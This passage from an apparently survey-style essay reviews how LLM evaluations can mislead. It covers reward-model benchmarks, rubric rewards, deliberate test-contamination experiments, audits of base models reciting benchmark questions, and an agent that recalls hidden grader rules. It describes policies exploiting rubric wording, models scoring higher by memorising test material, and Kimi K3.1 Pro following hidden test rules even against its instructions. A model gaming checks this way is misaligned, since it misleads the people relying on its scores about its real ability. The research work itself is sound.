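fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason)

On pairs from HelpSteer3, two reward models were almost equally accurate, Qwen3-14B at 74.1% and RRM-32B at 74.7%. But 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's had a wrong reason, so their fidelity scores, which count only correct verdicts with right reasons, were 44.5% and 30.6%. Lai and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B with each reward model. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

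Across all the reward models used for training, the policies' average performance correlated with accuracy at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, and with fidelity at 0.92 to 0.96. This is the strongest result in favour of any reward-model measure, but it seems to rest on only seven policies, including the one that collapsed. When we exclude that policy and recompute the correlations from the published scores, they rise to 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and fall to 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on each benchmark, but six policies are too few to establish a difference of that size.

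The two best policies also came from reward models that Lai and colleagues had trained to give matching reasons. Their success shows that the training method works, but it also raises the correlation. In one comparison that goes against the correlation, training Qwen3-14B only to pick the right answer lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.

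Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. When tested as a reward model, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons on all three benchmarks. Part of the fidelity score may therefore measure how much a model reasons like Gemini. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with people's on 53 examples and found close agreement, but those people also judged the reasons against Gemini's explanations. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also proposes aligning the reasoning of reward models, so other groups may soon test the idea on their own policies.

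### Benchmarks and the outcomes their authors choose

Researchers who publish a reward-model benchmark usually also choose the outcomes it has to predict. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark of questions about knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures. They trained policies with 17 reward models and tested the policies on three multilingual benchmarks of cultural knowledge. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

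A benchmark about culture should predict cultural outcomes better than a translated test of general ability. The comparison doesn't test whether CARB would also predict general outcomes better, which is the more interesting question. Also, GPT-4o helped write CARB's questions and graded two of the three outcome tests.

The benchmark and the evaluation of the trained policies overlap even more in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a list of what each of 2,830 users wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed each list and one that avoided it, and a reward model had to pick the one that followed it. The researchers then trained policies with six reward models, and an AI judge graded the policies' answers against the same users' lists.

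Even so, the rank correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's performance was only 0.37. A random ranking of the six reward models would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark score but produced the second-best policy. The correlation was calculated from only six reward models. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings on the grounds that each benchmark score comes from around a thousand pairs per subject area, but that only makes the individual scores precise. They also trained the policies without any penalty for moving away from the starting model, and two of the six ended up worse than that model.

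The table shows the new measures beside the older ones the researchers compared them with. The intervals are rough calculations from the number of policies, except in the CARB row, which uses the reported limits.

| New measure | Policies | New measure's correlation | Older measure's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, on RewardBench 2 pairs | 7 | 0.92 (0.56 to 0.99) | 0.38 (−0.52 to 0.88) |
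| CARB | 17 | above 0.77 (0.47 to 0.91) | below 0.32 (−0.19 to 0.69) |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | 0.37 (−0.63 to 0.91) | 0.14 (−0.76 to 0.86) |

Except for RewardBench 2, each new measure predicts outcomes better than the measure it is compared with, but its developers chose those outcomes. For CARB and Personalized RewardBench, the outcomes also closely match the benchmark's subject. Fidelity is a partial exception, because Lai and colleagues tested their policies on general benchmarks of mathematics, coding and conversation. Malik and colleagues reported that RewardBench 2 predicted PPO results about as poorly as its rivals did. All the intervals in each row overlap, though this is a crude check because both measures are tested on the same policies.

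Whether a reward model appears to help can even depend on which benchmark is used to evaluate the trained model. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with two new reward models and five existing ones. All five existing ones raised the model's AlpacaEval score, from 24 to between 41 and 52, but four of them lowered its Arena-Hard score, from 42 to between 37 and 40. Of these five, the reward model that produced the highest AlpacaEval score produced the lowest Arena-Hard score. A reward-model benchmark that predicted one set of scores well would therefore have predicted the other badly.

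The CARB results also leave the effect of lineage unclear. Zhang, Chen and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 model as Malik and colleagues and used reward models with various base models, yet found a strong correlation. They trained with GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores and so removes differences in scale. If scale caused the trouble with the Llama reward models, GRPO might avoid it. One could test this directly by training policies with the same reward models under both GRPO and the algorithm Malik and colleagues used.

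### Rewards from rubrics

Developers can also replace the learned score with a model's grade against a rubric of weighted criteria. In a simple version,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the nervous speaker, the rubric might give 5 points for suggesting something to do tonight, 3 for acknowledging the worry and 2 for being brief. A short, blunt answer with a suggestion would score 0.7, and a short, warm answer without one would score 0.5.

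People can read a rubric to see what it rewards, which they can't do with a learned score. But the rubric may omit something important or give criteria the wrong weights, or the grader may mark a criterion incorrectly. The policy may also learn to satisfy only the wording. With this rubric, for example, it could earn the 5 points by telling every speaker to rehearse all night.

The evidence on rubrics mostly concerns whether they help a model pick the better answer. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time without the user's rubric, and 98% to 99% of the time with the rubric and the user's history. This is weaker evidence for rubrics than the scores suggest, because Gemini had also written the answers from those rubrics and was largely recognising its own instructions. In practice, developers don't have the user's rubric, so Ma and colleagues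 trained a model to guess it from the user's past questions. Reward models often did better with the guessed rubric than with no information about the user, but they still scored far below 98%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained reward models to write culture-specific criteria before giving a verdict. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on CARB rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. A rival method with a comparable training setup reached 75.5%, so most of the gain probably came from the training data and about three points from the criteria.

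None of these correlation studies used rubrics as the reward for training a policy, so they can't show whether a rubric that picks good answers from a fixed set also trains a good policy. To test this, people could grade answers on the same criteria as the AI grader, which would catch grading errors. Other people, who haven't seen the rubric, could then compare the policy's answers from several points in training. If the rubric score kept rising while these people's preference for the answers fell, the policy would be exploiting the rubric.

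### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing study would train policies with about 60 reward models, each good enough that a developer might choose it. It would use two starting policies from different families, include reward models from each policy's lineage, and repeat every run three times. It would report results at fixed checkpoints rather than at the best one. Most importantly, people who hadn't built any of the benchmarks would choose the outcome measures before training began. With 60 reward models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.67, which is narrow enough to distinguish a useful benchmark from a useless one.

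That makes 360 training runs. If each takes 300 hours on an H100, a common data-centre chip, at $2.50 an hour, the computing costs $270,000. People could compare one policy from each of the 120 pairings with its starting model on 300 prompts, which requires 36,000 labels. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per label, this adds $36,000 to $360,000. The margin of error would be about six points per policy, which is acceptable for finding a trend across 60 policies but coarse for judging just one.

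The study would cost roughly $300,000 to $630,000, not counting any new reward models it needs. That is about the price of the small human-data contract Lambert describes, so a large laboratory could easily afford it, but few academic groups could.

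## Experiments that put test questions into training data on purpose

Finding a benchmark's test questions in a model's training data doesn't show how much they raised its score. Suppose a model answers 80% of the leaked questions correctly and 60% of the others. The leaked questions might be popular ones that many web pages explain, so the model could have reached 80% on them without seeing the questions themselves. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, adds that training on a question may not change how a model answers it.

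To measure the effect, researchers train two models that are as alike as possible and put test questions into the training data of only one:

effect of the leak = score with the test questions − score without them

Searches and statistical tests can suggest that a leak happened, but only planting one measures what it did to the score.

### A leak that fades and comes back

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied how test questions leaked into pretraining data affect models after post-training. They continued pretraining base versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. In the contaminated runs, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics set, and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They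 then trained the clean and contaminated models with either SFT or GRPO on the benchmarks' separate training questions.

The contaminated model's scores jumped when the test questions appeared in its training data, then fell until it had almost no advantage over the clean model by the end of pretraining. Post-training on clean data restored the advantage, which exceeded 2 points in every reported case except Qwen2.5 0.5B after SFT on GSM8K and reached about 4 points at most. A developer who measured the effect of the leak only at the end of pretraining would have concluded that it was harmless.

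Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two related benchmarks that had not been leaked into the training data. After SFT, the contaminated models gained an extra advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also had a smaller advantage on the unleaked ones, which suggests they had learned something more widely useful. The researchers suspect that the planted questions were good training data in exactly the format of the evaluation.

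That explanation is plausible, but GSMPlus is a weak control because it consists of edited GSM8K questions, and a model that remembers the originals might do better on those too. HumanEval is the better control because its questions don't come from GSM8K. Giving the clean model five copies of similar questions that aren't in the test would also help, by separating the effect of the leak from that of extra practice.

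The gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so at 60% accuracy the researchers' formula puts the margin of error on the difference between two models at about 3.7 points either way. The margin is about six points for MBPP, which has 500 questions. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably overstates the error, since both models answer the same questions. But it leaves out the variation between clean models trained with different random seeds, which the study doesn't measure. The strongest evidence is that the advantage returned in nearly every case.

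The findings on model size are more tentative because each model family had only two sizes. After SFT, larger models gained more on the leaked mathematics benchmark relative to the unleaked one, but the difference shrank after GRPO.

### More copies and more forgetting

Pretraining a model from scratch for every experiment is expensive, so in *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in one training run of 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. For the contamination experiment, they inserted questions and correct answers from seven benchmarks. They repeated different groups of questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and held out 10,000 questions.

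In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was about one point higher on questions that appeared four times than on the held-out ones, and 19 points higher on those that appeared 144 times. The gap also grew with model size.

To measure forgetting, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another set of questions only early in training, between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens. After another 150 billion tokens, much of the effect had disappeared. It was still statistically significant for questions that had appeared 144 times or four times, but not for the groups in between. The researchers suspect that the groups differed slightly to begin with. Such differences are a drawback of comparing different questions within one model, and a similar one could account for part of the one-point effect at four copies.

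Combining experiments could also distort the results if one experiment affected another. Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a partly trained model on each experiment's data and found no significant effect on the other nine. But training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. A similar gain from the leaked questions to the held-out ones would have hidden part of the effect, but there doesn't seem to have been one. A comparable model without the experiments did about equally well on the held-out questions (55.5%, against 55.2%).

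Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require written-out solutions, in the training data. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, which makes the comparison cleaner but limited them to models of at most 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed close to that of an uncontaminated model, but at around 100 copies it jumped to near its maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than one would expect from accidental contamination. Training for longer on fresh data weakened the effect.

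In their experiments, SFT on MATH's training problems made the test solutions less probable in models that had seen more than ten copies. These models were forgetting the memorised solutions but still learning, because SFT usually improved their predictions on problems with changed numbers. With fewer than ten copies, SFT helped. These results may be compatible with the apparently opposite ones from Kocyigit and Yildirim, who planted only five copies and measured the lead over a clean model that received the same SFT. Neither study covers both situations at the same model size.

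### Test questions in new words

Suppose a benchmark includes a question about how many loaves a baker has left after selling 48 in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. A teacher model that has seen this question writes one with the same calculation about a florist and 48 roses. A filter that looks for 13 identical words in a row, like the one GPT-3's developers used, would not detect the overlap.

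In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues showed that paraphrased and translated test questions can evade the filters meant to remove test questions from training data, and still raise scores. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues tested current filters on "semantic duplicates" that they had found in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Semantic duplicates are training examples that pose essentially the same task as a test question in different words. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.6% for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

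They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the original questions from both halves. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with ranges covering several ways of rewording. MuSR contains reasoning puzzles in story form, and ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles.

| Benchmark and copies | Leaked half | Other half | Related benchmark |
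|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, reworded | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0.0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had never seen as on the leaked ones, so it can't have been reciting answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, in which the model gets better at the benchmark without getting better at related tasks. It has much the same effect as benchmark-specific tuning, even if nobody intended it.

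The MuSR result has two weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the planted questions, and a better teacher produced larger gains, so Olmo may partly have learned a stronger model's method. The related benchmark was also so hard that Olmo scored close to chance on it, which made wider improvement hard to detect. On MBPP, reworded questions did raise the score on a related benchmark, HumanEval. For simple programming tasks, training on "duplicates" may just be useful practice, because a skill such as flattening a nested list helps users even if the model learned it from something resembling a test question.

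In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 reworded MuSR questions into 9,500 ordinary SFT examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unleaked half than after clean SFT. For Olmo, about half of that gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell between the fifth and tenth passes.

The MuSR experiment used four duplicates of each test question per 10,000 training examples, a rate based on the researchers' estimate for MBPP. But one basic programming exercise can resemble many MBPP questions, whereas each MuSR puzzle needed its own duplicates. As a result, 5% of the training examples were duplicates of test questions, which seems high for an accidental leak.

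Schaeffer and colleagues found no such transfer. When they reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models' accuracy fell to almost zero. But their clean models could solve almost none of these problems either, so the contaminated models could score only by reciting memorized answers. The 7- to 9-billion-parameter models, by contrast, were capable enough to use a reworded question.

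Singh's experiment uses Mistral 7B and a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. Each of 2,048 programming tasks has four options, and the correct one depends on an arbitrary code that a model can learn only from training. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on each half of the answers, and tested both on every task. Both versions got the same amount of practice, so extra practice can't explain any difference between them. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 10.7 points from the 25% expected by chance.

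Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the gains, but the code stayed the same, so a model could still use it to recall the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary reworded questions, which have no such code. Singh also repeated each record 32 times and set the strength of the added weights separately for each model and type of task, so the size of the effect partly depends on those choices.

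### When the teacher has seen the test

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what to leak, but a teacher model could also leak test material accidentally. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that synthetic data and distilled answers can carry a benchmark's content into training even after developers remove the original questions, though it doesn't measure how often this happens.

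Small experiments show that a teacher model can pass knowledge of test data to its students. In *Data Laundering* (2024), students that learned from a teacher trained on test questions scored higher on that test. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), students could pick up facts their teacher had memorised even when those facts were missing from the students' own training examples. Those students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each possible answer, which contain more information than the text in most synthetic datasets.

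A fair test compares students of a contaminated teacher with students of a clean teacher that is otherwise the same. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) includes this control for Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, but with only one run per configuration, so small differences could be due to chance. An experiment closer to practice would have both teachers write new questions as well as answers. Researchers could then check whether the contaminated teacher's questions resemble the test questions more than the clean teacher's do.

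### How reliable detectors are

Outsiders can't add test questions to the training data of a finished commercial model, so they can only look for signs that it has seen a benchmark, such as unusually high probability assigned to the wording of the questions. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) cites tests on 25 models in which only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. It attributes such failures to unsuitable comparison data and samples that are too small.

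*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes problems with two methods for detecting leaked test questions. One compares the suspected questions with similar questions that the model hasn't seen. If the unseen questions are harder or differ in style, the model will look more familiar with the suspected ones even without a leak. This caused false alarms on the DROP and MMLU benchmarks when the researchers used the standard test splits for comparison. The other method doesn't need natural comparison data, but ordinary benchmarks have too few questions for it to work.

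*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports much more optimistic results. Its method adds other examples from the same dataset to the prompt and treats a drop in the model's confidence about the target text as a sign of contamination. The method separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%, where 50% would be chance. But the two groups of datasets may also differ in age, subject or style. A stricter test would include the same dataset in one model's training data and leave it out of another's.

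In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning after contamination can weaken the signals detectors rely on, while the contaminated model keeps a score advantage.

### From small models to deployed ones

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 4 billion parameters, and Singh's 31-billion-parameter model was trained on the leaked answers only in fine-tuning. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained on 210 billion tokens, while Spiesberger and colleagues note that some Llama 4 runs used 30 trillion. Larger models seem to benefit more from a leak, but training on more fresh data makes them forget more of it. Deployed models are larger and train on more data, so it is hard to predict whether a leak would help them more or less than it helped the models in these experiments.

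Post-training adds to the uncertainty. A model has little time to forget test questions leaked in the last stage of training, but those questions may also be a tiny part of the data. Tülu 3's SFT set was about a hundred times as large as the one in the realistic MuSR experiment. The possible gain also depends on the benchmark. A model that would score 97% on GSM8K without a leak can gain at most three points from one. Leaks could raise scores much more on difficult benchmarks, but small models can barely attempt those.

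A large developer could close much of this gap fairly easily by writing a new benchmark, keeping it private, and planting a randomly chosen half of the questions in a real training run. It could then compare the model's scores on the two halves after every stage. Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments changed 1.8% of the training data and barely affected the model's general performance, and a single planted benchmark would change far less of the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk note that open training runs rarely include such experiments, and suspect that developers worry about harming the model.

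## Audits of released models, datasets and benchmarks

Auditors can search a model's training data for test questions if the developer has released it. If only the model is public, they have to look for traces of the test in the model's outputs. Some audits examine the benchmark itself, because a test that marks correct answers as wrong gives inaccurate scores even if none of its questions leaked into the training data.

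### Searching a dataset for test questions

The usual search looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that a test question shares with a training example. For Tülu 3, Ai2 used runs of eight words. For example, a benchmark might ask, "How far does a train travel in three hours at 60 mph?" This question has 12 words. A training example that asks the same question about a train at 90 mph shares three runs of eight with it, which cover 10 of the 12 words. Ai2 flagged a test question if more than half of it fell inside runs shared with a single training example, so it would flag this one even though the answer is different. Like the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested, this method can miss reworded questions.

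Ai2 found test questions in several popular post-training datasets, some of which Lambert lists in his book. UltraFeedback overlapped with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, overlapped with the MATH benchmark. At least the UltraFeedback overlap had an innocent cause, because the dataset's developers had used TruthfulQA as a source of prompts. Anyone who trained on UltraFeedback and then reported a TruthfulQA score was partly testing on training data, perhaps without knowing it.

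The leak of TruthfulQA questions into UltraFeedback may not have raised TruthfulQA scores much, because UltraFeedback pairs each question with answers from various models, and those answers may be wrong. Searching for such leaks requires access to the training data, and developers rarely publish their pretraining data.

### Letting a base model keep writing

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model. The auditors gave a base model a few solved examples and then a test question, as is common when evaluating base models, but let it continue after its answer. A base model usually continues in the same format with made-up questions, but some of the models wrote real benchmark questions instead. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in the benchmark's order and reproduced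 the typo "examble".

The auditors compared everything the models wrote with the rest of the test set. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing, but didn't count paraphrases or programs that solved the problem in a different way. They tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows some of the leak rates, followed by each model's average score on all 20 benchmarks.

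| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

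This is stronger evidence than most contamination tests provide. Older tests often give a model the first half of a question and ask for the rest, so the model can use the first half to guess. Here, the prompt contains no part of the reproduced question. The auditors name one exception, WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word. A model that sees one sentence can easily write the other, and 13% to 14% of the set was counted as leaked for each of the four models.

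A low leak rate is less informative than a high one. HumanEval+ contains the same 164 questions as HumanEval but can have different reference solutions. Under the strict rule, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+. If only the question has to match, the figures are 98.2% and 98.8%. The auditors also note that a rate of zero doesn't mean the training data was clean.

### How much the leaks raised ERNIE's score

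Marking every leaked question wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. This almost certainly understates its ability, because it assumes the model would have failed all of those questions without the leak. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, ERNIE's score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 95.8% on the same test with no detected leaks.

The published figures also give ERNIE's accuracy on the questions that didn't leak, which is the adjusted score divided by those questions' share of the total.

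| Benchmark | ERNIE, leaked questions | ERNIE, other questions | DeepSeek, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% | 51% |

On the two easier benchmarks, ERNIE did almost as well on the other questions as on the leaked ones. On GPQA-Main, which has graduate-level science questions, it scored 26 points higher on the leaked questions, and its lead over DeepSeek disappears without them. Memory plausibly helps most when a question is too hard to work out.

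If we drop the leaked questions from every benchmark instead of marking them wrong, ERNIE's average is about 84, and it stays in first place. That average is probably too high, because some of the remaining questions may have leaked without the model reproducing them. HumanEval also has only six problems left. The true effect of the leaks is therefore between about one and 17 points. The audit can't narrow that range, which would require a second model trained on the same data without the test questions.

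The adjustment is also slightly unfair to the cleaner models because it counts the WinoGrande matches as leaks, although the auditors say those matches aren't evidence of leakage. WinoGrande accounts for more than a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

### Exposure and intent

A match shows that the test was very probably in the training data, but not how it got there. According to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, a Chinese news report on the release of 5 November 2026, Baidu trained the model on 33.5 trillion tokens, including web pages and code repositories. Public repositories contain complete benchmark files, so a crawler could easily pick one up, and the model would learn the questions in order. Adding the file on purpose would leave the same traces. ERNIE leaked 85% of OpenBookQA and the other three models leaked none of it, which suggests something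 unusual about Baidu's data, but one carelessly included source could explain the difference.

Baidu doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. IT之家's *百度文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* reports that Baidu released the weights of a post-trained version later in November. Post-training won't necessarily remove the problem. In experiments by Kocyigit and Yildirim, it brought back the advantage from leaked questions.

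Baidu also offers the base model as a starting point for research on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A researcher who tests a new training method on it using GSM8K could mistake the model's recall for an improvement from the method.

### Random rewards that raised a score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using GRPO with random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards.

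Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had whatever raised its score. Shao and colleagues think it was the skill of reasoning in code. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it doesn't run, and its answers are more accurate when they include code. GRPO limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token, and this limit happens to favour what the model already tends to write. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

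Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that MATH-500 questions had leaked into Qwen's training data. When they gave Qwen the first 60% of each question, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen completed none of the problems in a newer set. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have leaked, and only correct rewards produced steady gains on these.

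Their completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show that the leak explains the gain. A training method that strengthens whatever a model already tends to write could strengthen a memorised solution as easily as a habit of writing code, so the two explanations can share a mechanism. The arithmetic problems don't show which explanation is right, because long calculations are a different kind of task, and writing code without running it may not help with them. New competition problems about as hard as MATH would be a better test. If random rewards still raised the score on those, the explanation based on skill would be much stronger.

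A gain on MATH-500 from one Qwen model is weak evidence that a new training method works. Repeating the experiment on a base model from another family is a fairly easy precaution.

### Changing the questions slightly

If a model has learned a benchmark instead of the skill behind it, its score should fall when the questions change slightly. *CleanScore* (2026) compares scores on public questions with scores on fresh ones, and uses controls to estimate how much the scores would differ without a leak. The researchers fixed their rule for claiming contamination before they tested any model. They audited five open models of up to about 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and none of the ten model-benchmark pairs met the rule.

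This is somewhat reassuring about those models, though the ARC-Challenge test couldn't detect memorised answer options. One of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is related to the model in the random-reward dispute, but that dispute concerns a different benchmark.

MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026), applies the idea to coding agents, which are models that work on a codebase over many steps. It alters 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's developers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects concerned, which limits contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. The auditors behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two agents:

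| Agent | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The score drops on the altered tasks suggest that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, since they add a requirement that a model can miss. If DeepSeek had never seen a DeepSWE task but overlooked the new requirement in 17.5% of the solutions that would otherwise have passed, its score would still fall from 75.8% to 62.5%. For Kimi, the rate would have to be about 19%. Either extra difficulty or equal familiarity with the benchmark would produce similar drops in both agents, as the replication found.

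A model released before DeepSWE would provide a useful control, because it can't have been trained on the tasks. If its score fell just as much, the alterations would explain the drop. Designers of a new benchmark could do even better by writing two versions of each task and publishing one, chosen at random. The private version would then be no harder on average than the public one.

### An agent that follows rules nobody gave it

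The text a model writes while working on a task can also reveal rules from a benchmark's hidden tests. Terminal-Bench sets tasks for agents in a command-line environment and grades the results with tests that the agents can't see. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker report in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 treated rules from these tests as part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, K3.1 still followed the hidden rule. Their report is not peer reviewed.

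The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated a possible hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on 1 of 63. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. In a second test, the auditors wrote the start of each model's reasoning and had the model list the instructions it had received. K3.1 Pro listed at least one possible hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6.

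An automatic judge produced these counts, so they depend on how often it reported a false match. The comparison with K3 helps only if the judge does so equally often for both models. If K3.1 Pro writes longer lists of supposed instructions, the judge has more chances to report a false match. A person should check the flagged cases, which wouldn't take long because there are 43 for K3.1 Pro across the two tests.

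Some of the rules are also easy to guess. One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and it doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for these voices, so a model trained on them might produce similar ones without having seen the test.

Stronger evidence comes from a task on beta radiation in food. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation and had a physical reason for making it, but rejected it on the grounds that its instructions prohibited it. The task contains no such prohibition, and the auditors found no other source for it in what the model had read. The hidden test accepts the answer the model submitted. Together with the edited tasks, where the model kept following a rule that its instructions contradicted, this makes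 exposure to the tests the most likely explanation. The evidence doesn't show how the model was exposed to the tests or how many points the exposure added to its score.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A hidden rule is only worth remembering if the task doesn't state it. In an older version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, this was a common defect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 28 of its tasks, about a third, needed repair. In 57% of these, the tests didn't match the instructions. One task asked agents to speed up a database query, and its test also required the database file to remain identical down to the last byte, which the instructions didn't mention. Another 43% had stopped working properly because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed. In 29%, the limits on memory, processing power or time were at fault. (Some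 tasks had more than one defect.)

SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem, even though people had checked its tasks in advance. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes it as 500 Python problems from GitHub, mostly simple bug fixes in familiar projects. In early 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. It found flawed tests in 59.4% of them and stopped using the benchmark, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

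OpenAI chose to audit the problems where faulty tests were most likely, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more. Many of the flawed tests reject correct solutions, so a capable model that has never seen the problems will fail some that another model will pass by remembering the official fix. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and faulty tests can increase the advantage this gives them. Higher scores near the top of the ranking may therefore partly reflect better recall of the fixes.

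Tests that measure speed have a further weakness, because the result depends on the machine. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines three benchmarks in which agents have to make software run faster. The researchers ran the official solution to every task on four cloud machines, three times over. They checked whether each solution still met the standard that had originally qualified the task as valid:

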